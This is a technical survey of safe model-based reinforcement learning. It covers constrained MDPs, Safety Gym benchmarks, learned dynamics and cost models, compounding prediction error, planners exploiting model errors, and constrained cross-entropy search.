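# Safe reinforcement learning with learned models: constrained planning, cross-entropy search and penalties for model error

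## The problem: keeping costs low while the agent is still learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harmful behaviour, and in its stricter form this requirement applies during training as well as afterwards. Some methods try to meet it with a learned model, a function fitted to data that predicts what an action will lead to. The agent can use these predictions to evaluate actions before taking them and carry out only those that look safe.

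A small robot on a flat floor has to reach a marked goal, with circular danger zones in between. It starts with no description of how its motors move it and no formula for telling dangerous positions from safe ones. It has only sensor readings and a signal that switches on whenever it enters a zone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, chose this case because the robot lacks both the description and the formula. Their other example is a car that sees only camera images. Engineers can easily collect records of past accidents, but nobody can write down a rule that identifies every image of a dangerous situation.

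### The test environments

The robot comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei built at OpenAI and described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two of its robots appear throughout this literature. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight.

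In the Goal task, the reward grows as the robot approaches the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The goal then moves to a new place while everything else stays in place. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so incurs a cost. Vases are small fragile blocks, and in level 2 of the task touching or moving one also incurs a cost. Level 1 has fewer hazards and a single vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost. At every step, the environment returns a cost of 1 if the robot did anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, separately from the reward. An episode, one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator generates a new layout for each episode so that the agent can't memorize a route.

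Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after the software that linked Safety Gym to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates in 2021. They kept the robots and tasks and added new ones, including tasks with several agents or with camera input only. They also retuned Point and Car, which had oscillated too much, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), a recent study on the new suite, gives the exact layouts. For Point, level 1 has 8 hazards and one harmless vase, and level 2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases. The robot observes 12 readings of its own motion and three rings of 16 distance bins, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases.

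### The constrained problem

Researchers usually write such a task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$, together with a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state a choice of action, possibly a random one. The task is to solve

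$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C .$$

The number $C$ is the cost limit, and a policy that stays within it is feasible. An infeasible policy is ruled out, however much reward it collects. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues summed the costs of a whole episode without discounting and set the limit at 25, which allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 on average.

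The constraint applies to the expected cost, so a feasible policy can still produce individual episodes with a cost far above 25 if enough others fall below it. Stricter versions limit the probability that the total cost passes a given level, limit the mean cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, or set a separate limit for every state. Liu and colleagues require zero cost at every predicted step.

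Constrained reinforcement learning keeps cost separate from reward because subtracting a fixed penalty for each unsafe step doesn't guarantee an acceptable level of safety. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the profitable choice. The designer can't work out beforehand which fine produces which collision rate. Too small a fine yields a dangerous driver, and too large a fine may yield a car that never learns to drive. Even a fine that eventually leads to careful driving doesn't enforce a limit on collisions during training. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

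The adjustable fine is called the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. The algorithm maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-C)$. It raises $\lambda$ while the cost $J_c(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $C$ and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit.

Ray and colleagues add that a separate cost function should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward does, since "do not strike a human" holds whatever the robot is building. They also consider the objection that constraints might only move the specification problem, since somebody still has to specify the cost, and an error there would make the agent unsafe just as an error in the reward would. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, and that separating what the agent should do from what it should not do should make both easier to learn. They call this a conjecture, and their experiments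 do not test it.

Most studies of learned models measure themselves against four model-free methods, which improve a policy directly from experience without learning to predict the environment:

- PPO-Lagrangian takes proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and adds a Lagrange multiplier on cost.
- TRPO-Lagrangian does the same with trust region policy optimization, an older algorithm that enforces the limit on each update more formally.
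- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) computes at each update the best nearby policy that satisfies an approximation of the constraint.
- FOCOPS solves the constrained update without first restricting itself to policies that the neural network can represent, and then projects the solution back onto those.

In theory, CPO is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the cost limit at every update. In the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, run on 18 Safety Gym environments with three random seeds each, it exceeded the limit in almost all of them. Its average excess was 59% of that of plain PPO, which ignores cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in the updates. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess to under 3% of plain PPO's, but it earned only 24% of plain PPO's return. It earned about a third on Point and Car, and practically nothing on the four-legged robot Doggo. These figures come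 from hand-tuned settings, and other settings might do better.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A benchmark that evaluates only the final policy leaves out the costs incurred during training. An agent may crash a thousand times before it learns to drive carefully, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. The CMDP defines which policies are feasible, but not how an agent should behave before it has found one. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run whose average episode stayed within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They concede that the average over a long run can hide a bad start, and that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe can have the same rate as a steady one.

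Other studies count violations, but some count the episodes that exceed the limit and others count unsafe steps. Suppose two agents each run ten episodes under a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The first takes 26 unsafe steps in every episode, while the second takes 500 in its first episode and none afterwards. The second agent has far fewer violating episodes (1 against 10) but more unsafe steps (500 against 260), and it looks perfect if only final cost is measured, because its last episode has a cost of zero.

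Real results show the same effect. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) counts the episodes that violated the constraint under its model-based method, CAP, which adds an estimate of the model's error to the predicted cost. In one task, Car-Racing, each step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0. In the other, HalfCheetah, a simulated runner must keep its average speed below half that of an unconstrained expert. The final cost below is the average over the last ten episodes.

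| Task (cost limit) | Method | Training steps | Return | Final cost | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (0) | PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 |
| Car-Racing (0) | FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172.0 |
| Car-Racing (0) | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| HalfCheetah (152) | PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah (152) | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,436.8 | 150.7 | 108.0 |
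| HalfCheetah (152) | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591.4 | 160.2 | 202.8 |
| HalfCheetah (152) | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a slightly lower cost than CAP but had more episodes with violations during training. Its return was below the 3.9 achieved with random actions, so its car probably stopped skidding because it was barely racing. Nearly half of CAP's 200 episodes also contained a skid.

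The violation counts in the HalfCheetah rows are not directly comparable because the runs differ in length. PPO-Lagrangian has 108 violating episodes and CAP has 1.7, but PPO-Lagrangian ran for ten times as many episodes. The shares are about 11% and 2%, still a large difference in CAP's favour, at a similar return. After 100,000 steps, PPO-Lagrangian has no violating episodes, fewer than CAP, because its runner has not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

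Liu and colleagues count violating steps over the first 10,000 steps of training. Younger ends each episode at its first violation and reports the share of episodes that fail, so a brief contact with a hazard counts the same as a long stay inside it. A policy with one unsafe step in every episode would fail every episode by Younger's measure but stay well within the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues set. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and the length of the run.

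### What a model offers in exchange

Model-free methods such as PPO and TRPO take many unsafe steps because each update uses only the latest batch of experience. They collect the batch with the current policy, over 30,000 steps in the Point and Car experiments of Ray and colleagues, and discard it after the update. A batch with no unsafe steps contains no examples of where the danger lies. Its low cost also reduces $\lambda$, which makes the short cut through the hazards attractive again, and $\lambda$ rises only after new violations. Ray and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of methods that do not store past experience, and name model-based learning as one way around it. Their Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so even a cost rate of exactly 0.025, which counts as success, means 250,000 unsafe steps.

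A learned model lets the agent reuse each real step many times. Every recorded transition helps fit the model, and the agent can then simulate entering hazards repeatedly without entering a real one. On the level 1 Goal task with Point, Liu and colleagues report that their planner converged after 5,000 initial steps of random actions and 5,000 further steps, while TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. They describe this as 40 times more efficient, but the ratio of these step counts is 400. Their planner averaged 16 unsafe steps over the first 10,000 training steps. However, they made prediction easier by replacing the suite's default distance readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, so their results do not transfer directly to agents that use the default sensors.

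The saving has two limits. Without prior knowledge, the agent has to meet some hazards before it can predict them, and Liu and colleagues accept early violations as inevitable unless accident records or a simulator can supply the unsafe examples. The predictions can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy that satisfies the cost constraint in the learned model may violate it in the real environment, because the model's errors carry over into the cost estimate.

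Model-based safe learning repeats a simple loop:

1. Fit the model to all the data collected so far.
2. Use the model to find a policy, or a plan of action, with high predicted reward and a predicted cost within the limit.
3. Act on it in the real environment.
4. Add the new transitions, with their true rewards and costs, to the data, and start again.

Many of these systems combine the second and third steps through model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the planner observes the current state and searches for a sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ that maximizes the predicted reward over a planning horizon of $H$ steps and satisfies the cost constraint in the model. The agent carries out only $a_0$, observes the resulting state and plans again from there. Liu and colleagues used a horizon of 8, so their planner discarded seven of every eight actions it had planned. Replanning helps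 because prediction errors build up along a sequence and each new observation resets them. Most systems search by sampling, usually with the cross-entropy method, which draws many candidate sequences and concentrates on the best. When the observations are images, a world model compresses them into a short list of numbers and makes its predictions in that form.

How much the planner should trust a prediction depends on why the prediction might be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, a robot may never have driven over a patch of floor, and a few visits would be enough to learn how it moves there. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If a wheel slips on one turn in ten, the robot can estimate that rate accurately from a thousand turns but still can't predict whether the wheel will slip on the next one. The planner can only guard against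 such slips by keeping the robot away from the hazard.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the robot may have to risk a violation to collect data near a hazard. A common way to estimate this uncertainty without going there is to train several models on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Liu and colleagues do this, and they also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so their problem has no aleatoric uncertainty. Ma and colleagues allow random transitions, and one of their test environments, a grid of 64 cells, has them.

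## Learned models of dynamics and cost, and how a planner exploits their errors

To reject a dangerous plan, a planner has to predict where each action leads (the dynamics) and whether the resulting state is unsafe (the cost). Every step the agent takes gives it an example of the dynamics, but examples of unsafe states are much rarer. Liu and colleagues therefore learn the dynamics and the cost with separate models. For the dynamics, researchers have mostly used Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks or latent world models.

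### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of an action from the outcomes of similar actions in similar states. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, built their robot-learning method PILCO on such a model. Its input $x$ is the state and action together, and its output is the change in the state, with a separate process for each state variable. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are:

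$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\ell_i$ sets how far input $i$ can move before the old outcome says little about the new one. Training selects the length scales, the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma_w^2$ that make the recorded changes $y$ most probable. For a new input, the model then gives a mean and a variance:

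$$m=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v=k_{**}-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities among the recorded inputs, $k_*$ the similarities between the new input and each recorded one, and $k_{**}$ the similarity of the new input to itself. Far from all data, $k_*$ shrinks to zero, so the predicted change also goes to zero and the variance rises to its maximum, $\sigma_f^2$. A deterministic model fitted to the same data would return an essentially arbitrary prediction there, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

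Predicting several steps ahead is harder because the input to the second step is uncertain and the exact distribution of the output has no closed form. PILCO approximates this distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching. Deisenroth and colleagues also tried linearizing the model, which can make the predicted distribution too narrow.

Gaussian processes learn from very little data, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared one with their own neural networks. The Gaussian process did slightly better at swinging up a pole on a cart, a task with four state variables, but they could not feasibly run it on their larger tasks. The usual kernels also assume smooth dynamics, whereas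 a robot's motion changes abruptly when it hits something.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks can handle large datasets and abrupt changes, but they overfit when data is scarce. PETS, the method of Chua and colleagues, addresses this with several networks that each predict a distribution. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next state. Its training loss is

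$$\sum_n\big[\mu(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma(s_n,a_n).$$

The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance. The second term grows with the variance, so a network can't lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the real scatter of outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This variance doesn't indicate where data is missing. Nothing in the loss controls the variance away from the training points, and Chua and colleagues saw it sometimes collapse to zero or grow very large there. They fixed this by keeping the variance within the range found on the training data.

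PETS estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of five networks. Each network is trained on $N$ random draws with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions, so its training set contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. In a small test on a noisy sine curve with a gap in the data, the predictions of two such networks agreed near the data points and diverged far from them.

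Liu and colleagues use a simpler version. Each network outputs a single prediction, minimizes the squared error and trains on 80% of the data. They use four networks for Point and five for Car, and take the variance across the networks' predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. This leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which their problem doesn't have because it is deterministic.

To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS uses trajectory sampling:

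1. Make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each to one of the networks.
2. For each particle, draw the next state from the distribution that its network predicts for the first planned action.
3. Repeat with the next action until the planning horizon.
4. Average the total reward over the particles.

In the variant TS∞, each particle keeps its network for the whole trajectory, so the planner can separate aleatoric uncertainty, the spread among particles that share a network, from epistemic uncertainty, the spread between the networks' averages. In TS1, each particle draws a new network at every step, which mixes the two. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a one-dimensional random walk in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. Over a long prediction, TS1 makes the walk look far more random than it is, because disagreement between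 the networks accumulates as if it were noise.

On HalfCheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free algorithm, and 1/125 as many as PPO. Chua and colleagues also removed components one at a time. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the pole, and a single deterministic network did worst. The type of model mattered much more than the method of propagating uncertainty. These tests measured only reward, so they don't show how often each model would have led to a constraint violation.

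### Latent world models

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the next action, and a single image may not show everything that matters. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model for this case, as part of an agent called PlaNet. It compresses the history of images $o$ and actions $a$ into a latent state with two parts:

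$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

The deterministic part $h_t$, 200 numbers in PlaNet, serves as memory. The random part $z_t$, 30 numbers, allows for several possible futures. From both parts, the model predicts the image and the reward. An encoder $q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$ estimates $z_t$ once the real image is available. Training maximizes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

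The first expectation is high when the latent state holds enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. This divergence is small when the prediction made before the image arrives matches the estimate made afterwards. The term trains the model to predict without images, as it must during planning.

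At each step, PlaNet runs ten rounds of the cross-entropy method with 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions. It generates no images while planning, and it scores each candidate on a single random trajectory so that it can evaluate more candidates. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 662 on a cheetah running task, against 524 for the model-free algorithm D4PG after 100,000 episodes. On a finger-spinning task, D4PG scored higher, with 985 against PlaNet's 700.

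The deterministic and random parts of the latent state both matter, and the agent did not learn at all without the random part. Hafner and colleagues argue that the planner can easily exploit inaccuracies in a purely deterministic model, and suggest that the noise may act as a safety margin.

The Dreamer agents, successors to PlaNet, keep this type of model but use its predicted trajectories to train a policy, so they don't need to search at every step. Versions 2 and 3 replace the Gaussian $z_t$ with discrete variables.

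The spread of $z_t$ reflects the possible futures that the model has learned, but it doesn't show where data is missing. Researchers therefore often add an ensemble of small networks that predict the next latent state, and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. However, *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that this disagreement can fall over long predictions while the real error grows.

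### Learning cost from few violations

When the environment reports only safe or unsafe, learning the cost is a classification problem. Liu and colleagues train a classifier that outputs 0 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one. The planner runs this classifier on every state the dynamics model predicts and sums the outputs.

Nearly all the examples are safe. Their planner averaged 16 unsafe steps in 10,000 on level 1 with Point. At that rate, a classifier that labelled every state safe would be right 99.84% of the time but miss every violation. A planner that relied on it would treat every plan as feasible and drive through the hazards. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of a cost model. Recall, the share of unsafe states that the classifier detects, is a better one. The imbalance also grows as the agent becomes safer, because it collects fewer unsafe examples.

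Liu and colleagues take two measures against this. They use LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, instead of a neural network, because they consider it more robust to unbalanced data and think it needs less computation. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their classifier has 400 trees with at most 12 leaves each. They also store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. If the cap is five to one, a classifier that labels everything safe is right on at most 83% of its training data, so training would push it away from that answer.

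Rebalancing makes danger far more common in the classifier's training data than in reality, so the classifier tends to raise false alarms. Rebalancing is still usually worthwhile, because a false alarm only makes the robot take a detour, while a missed hazard leads to a constraint violation. Liu and colleagues do not isolate the benefit of rebalancing in their experiments, since all the planners they compare use the same cost model.

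There is also only one classifier. If it labels a type of hazard as safe floor, the planner will accept a path through that hazard even when all the dynamics networks predict the same path. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, similarly distinguishes a model that mispredicts the physical outcome from a planner that lacks the right safety objective. Better dynamics data would fix only the first problem.

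### How errors compound

To predict several steps ahead, a model takes its own output as its next input. An error in the first step therefore shifts the starting point of the second. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on the total error for a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose that every one-step prediction is within $\Delta$ of the truth. Suppose also that one step moves two nearby states apart by a factor of at most $K$, known as the Lipschitz constant. The error $\delta(n)$ after $n$ steps then satisfies

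$$\delta(n)\le K\,\delta(n-1)+\Delta,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \delta(n)\le\Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}K^i .$$

The term $K\,\delta(n-1)$ is the old error after one more step of growth, and $\Delta$ is the new error that the step adds. For random transitions, the bound measures the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of states. With a one-step error of 0.01, it gives:

| Growth factor $K$ | After 8 steps | After 30 steps |
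|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
| 1.1 | 0.114 | 1.645 |

If the unit is metres, a model that is 1 centimetre off after one step may be 11 centimetres off after 8 steps and more than 1.5 metres off after 30. This is a worst case, and in practice some errors cancel, but Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

The error in a plan's total cost or reward can grow faster than the error in the state, because it adds up the errors from every step. With $K=1$, the state error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its sum over the plan grows with the square of that number. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth a major issue and attributes it mainly to fitting an unconstrained model to minimize prediction error.

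One remedy is to constrain the model's Lipschitz constant, since the bound depends on the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. But if the real dynamics are less smooth than the constraint allows, the model will get some single steps wrong, which raises $\Delta$. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead uses a model that takes the current state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the final state directly, so it never reuses its own output. Hafner and colleagues tried training on predictions several steps ahead, which improved several of their models, but the final version of PlaNet did not need it.

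The bound also requires $\Delta$ to hold for every state and action. Testing on held-out data measures the average error in situations that resemble the training data, but a planner can choose actions that lead to situations unlike those in the data.

### Why search makes errors worse

A planner compares hundreds of candidates and keeps those with the best predictions. A candidate can get a good prediction because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the search has no way to separate the two cases. Decision theorists call the resulting bias the optimizer's curse, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that a model-free agent corrects such errors by trial and error, but planning inside a model has no such correction.

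Suppose a planner has 500 plans with the same true cost, and each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average. An error below −2.99 has a probability of about 1 in 720, so there is an even chance that at least one of the 500 estimates is that far off. On average, the lowest estimate is 3.04 standard deviations too low. This average is 1.54 with 10 plans and about 3.7 with 5,000.

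*Search or Scoring* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, gives a general rule for how much better the chosen plan looks than it is. If the $N$ candidates differ little in true cost and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, this bias is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. For 500 candidates the formula gives $3.5\sigma$, somewhat above the exact $3.04\sigma$. The bias is smaller when the true costs differ more, because plans are then chosen more often for their low true cost. If the true costs are also normal and vary as much as the errors, it falls to about $2.1\sigma$.

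The calculation assumes a fixed set of candidates, but the cross-entropy method samples each round near the best-scoring candidates from the previous one, so the candidates' errors are no longer independent. *Search or Scoring* therefore treats its formulas as predictions to test rather than as guarantees.

A cost limit creates a similar bias even when the planner maximizes reward rather than minimizing cost. If all 500 plans exceed the limit by two standard deviations of the error, about 11 will still appear feasible, and the planner will choose among them. If they exceed it by three standard deviations, there is still about an even chance that at least one appears feasible.

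Errors that affect all candidate plans equally are also more dangerous under a constraint. They don't change the ranking of the plans, so they do no harm to a planner that only picks the highest-ranked one. But if the model underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, plans that exceed the cost limit can pass the check.

Exploitation has been severe in some experiments. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners on reward functions learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task, whereas with a perfect reward function it maintained or improved the return on all but one. Tests on held-out data did not reveal the problem. In a task with a drawer, the learned reward function had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ones. The study tested only learned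 rewards, but a planner can exploit errors in a learned cost function in the same way.

Younger found a milder effect. He compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the actual return for planners that sample, one that follows gradients through the model, and one that does both. All of them overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 and by 2.41 to 2.56 at a horizon of 30. Younger expected some overestimation because he had deliberately fitted the estimate of rewards beyond the horizon to favour better outcomes. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated the least at a horizon of 10 but the most at 20 and 30. Younger found no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than the sampling planners did. He compared only returns, so the bias in predicted cost could be different.

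### Which model choices reduce the bias

Averaging several models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. With five independent models, the error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt5$, and the expected bias among 500 equal plans falls from 3.04 to 1.36. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls only to 2.35. Networks trained on different samples of the same data will share many errors, because a region that the robot never visited is missing from all the samples.

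*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans* (2026) tested a form of averaging that combines versions of a model saved at different points in training. This reduced selection errors more than using the same computation on one model. However, it multiplied the computation needed for each prediction by the number of versions, and it could not correct errors in the objective. The tasks were short, and success rates were already near the maximum.

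Simulating more particles per plan reduces sampling noise, which matters for a planner like PlaNet that uses a single trajectory per candidate. It doesn't correct errors in the model, because the average converges to the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. Searching over more candidates doesn't correct these errors either. It makes the planner more likely to find a good plan, but also more likely to find one whose cost the model badly underestimates.

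Probabilistic predictions help mainly over long horizons. Chua and colleagues found that their deterministic models did badly on HalfCheetah when the horizon was too long, while the probabilistic ones still worked. As the particles spread out, the expected reward of distant steps depends less on the planned actions, so those steps have little effect on which actions the planner chooses.

Shortening the prediction horizon limits compounding errors, but it also leaves out dangers further ahead. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead stop a prediction when its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, either at a single step or in total along the trajectory. This keeps the agent out of regions where the model's errors are likely to be large, if that uncertainty reliably indicates error.

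An uncertainty estimate has no effect unless the planner uses it. Suppose four of five networks predict that a plan is safe, with a cost of 0, and the fifth predicts that it enters a hazard, with a cost of 1. The average predicted cost is 0.2, so a planner that requires the average to stay below 0.5 will accept the plan. A planner that uses the highest of the five predictions, as the robust cross-entropy method does, will reject it.

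## Cross-entropy search under constraints

The cross-entropy method (CEM) maximizes a single score, such as the predicted reward of a plan. To respect a cost limit as well, a planner must either subtract a penalty for predicted cost from the score or change the rule that picks the best candidates. The changed rule usually ranks candidates by cost before reward, and small differences in how it does this can change which plan the agent carries out.

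### The plain method

CEM only needs to evaluate candidates, so it works with any model, including one whose output jumps from safe to unsafe. Amos and Yarats (2020), in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, describe the usual version. The user chooses the number of candidates $N$, the number of elites $k$, the number of rounds and a starting distribution. This is usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each number in a candidate. Each round has four steps:

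1. Draw $N$ candidates $X_1,\dots,X_N$ from the current distribution.
2. Compute the score of each candidate.
3. Keep the $k$ candidates with the best scores, the elites.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites:

$$\mu=\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{elites}}X_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{elites}}(X_i-\mu)^2 .$$

After the last round, the method returns the mean. The fourth step gives the Gaussian under which the elites are most probable. This Gaussian also minimizes a measure of mismatch called cross-entropy, after which the method is named.

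For a robot with two motors and a planning horizon of 8, a candidate consists of 16 numbers. Liu and colleagues draw 500 candidates per round and keep 12 as elites. They stop after about 8 rounds, or earlier if the elites' variances sum to less than 0.01. Choosing one action can therefore take about 32,000 predicted steps from each network in the ensemble. Amos and Yarats count 120,000 for PlaNet, whereas a trained policy network needs a single evaluation.

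CEM may miss the best plan. Its Gaussian has only one peak and usually narrows from round to round, so the search can settle in a mediocre region before it has sampled a better one.

### Ranking by cost before reward

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the constraint into the third step. Their method searches over policies, not plans. Each candidate is a vector $\theta$ with all the weights of a policy network. To evaluate it, they run the policy for several trajectories and estimate its expected objective $J(\theta)$ and its expected cost $J_c(\theta)$. With $\rho$ as the share of candidates to keep, they select the elites as follows:

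- If fewer than a share $\rho$ of the candidates are feasible, keep those with the lowest cost, whatever their objective.
- Otherwise, keep the feasible candidates with the highest objective.

The search first moves towards the feasible region and then improves the objective inside it, so it can start without a feasible policy. (The pseudocode in the conference paper reverses the inequality for feasible candidates, but the text correctly defines them as those with $J_c\le C$.) Earlier cross-entropy planners for robot motion discarded every trajectory that broke a constraint. Wen and Topcu treat this as the special case of a yes-or-no cost. Such a cost gives the search no direction when every candidate fails.

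Their refit also differs from the plain one in that it weights each elite by its objective value and moves the distribution only part of the way towards the elites.

### What the convergence result covers

Wen and Topcu analyse the search by treating its many small random updates as an approximation of a smooth path. Let $\eta$ be the vector of averages that describes the sampling distribution. For a Gaussian, it contains the means of the weights and of their products. Let $\Gamma(\theta)$ be the same quantities for one candidate, and let $S(\theta)$ be 1 for an elite and 0 otherwise. With perfect estimates, one round changes $\eta$ by

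$$\eta_{l+1}-\eta_l=\alpha_l\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[J(\theta)\,S(\theta)\,\Gamma(\theta)]}{\mathbb{E}[J(\theta)\,S(\theta)]}-\eta_l\right).$$

The fraction is the weighted average over the elites, and $\alpha_l$ is the step size in round $l$. As the steps shrink, the sequence follows the ordinary differential equation $d\eta/dt=\tilde L(\eta)$, where $\tilde L$ stands for the expression in the large brackets. The proof needs these assumptions:

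- The sampling distribution belongs to the natural exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, and has not collapsed in any direction.
- The step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The number of candidates per round keeps growing.
- The thresholds that separate elites from other candidates are unique. $\tilde L$ is continuous, and the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point.
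- $J$ and $J_c$ are bounded, and $J$ stays above some positive number. The policy weights and the parameters of the distribution lie in closed, bounded sets, and the search never reaches the edge of the latter.

Under these assumptions, the search converges with probability 1 to an internally chain recurrent set. From any point in such a set, the path of the equation can return to that point, if necessary with arbitrarily small nudges. The set may be a cycle, but if all equilibria of the equation are isolated, the search converges to one of them.

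Wen and Topcu point out that the method can still end in a local optimum. Their theorems also don't rule out convergence to an infeasible policy, such as one whose cost is above the allowed maximum even though no nearby policy has a lower cost. The theorems cover only the search's behavior as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so they don't bound the constraint violations along the way.

A planner that uses CEM at every step doesn't meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues run about 8 rounds with 500 candidates each and refit the distribution completely every time, so their sample size doesn't grow and their step size doesn't shrink. The convergence result therefore doesn't cover their planner, and even if it did, it would apply only to the cost that the model predicts, not to the real cost.

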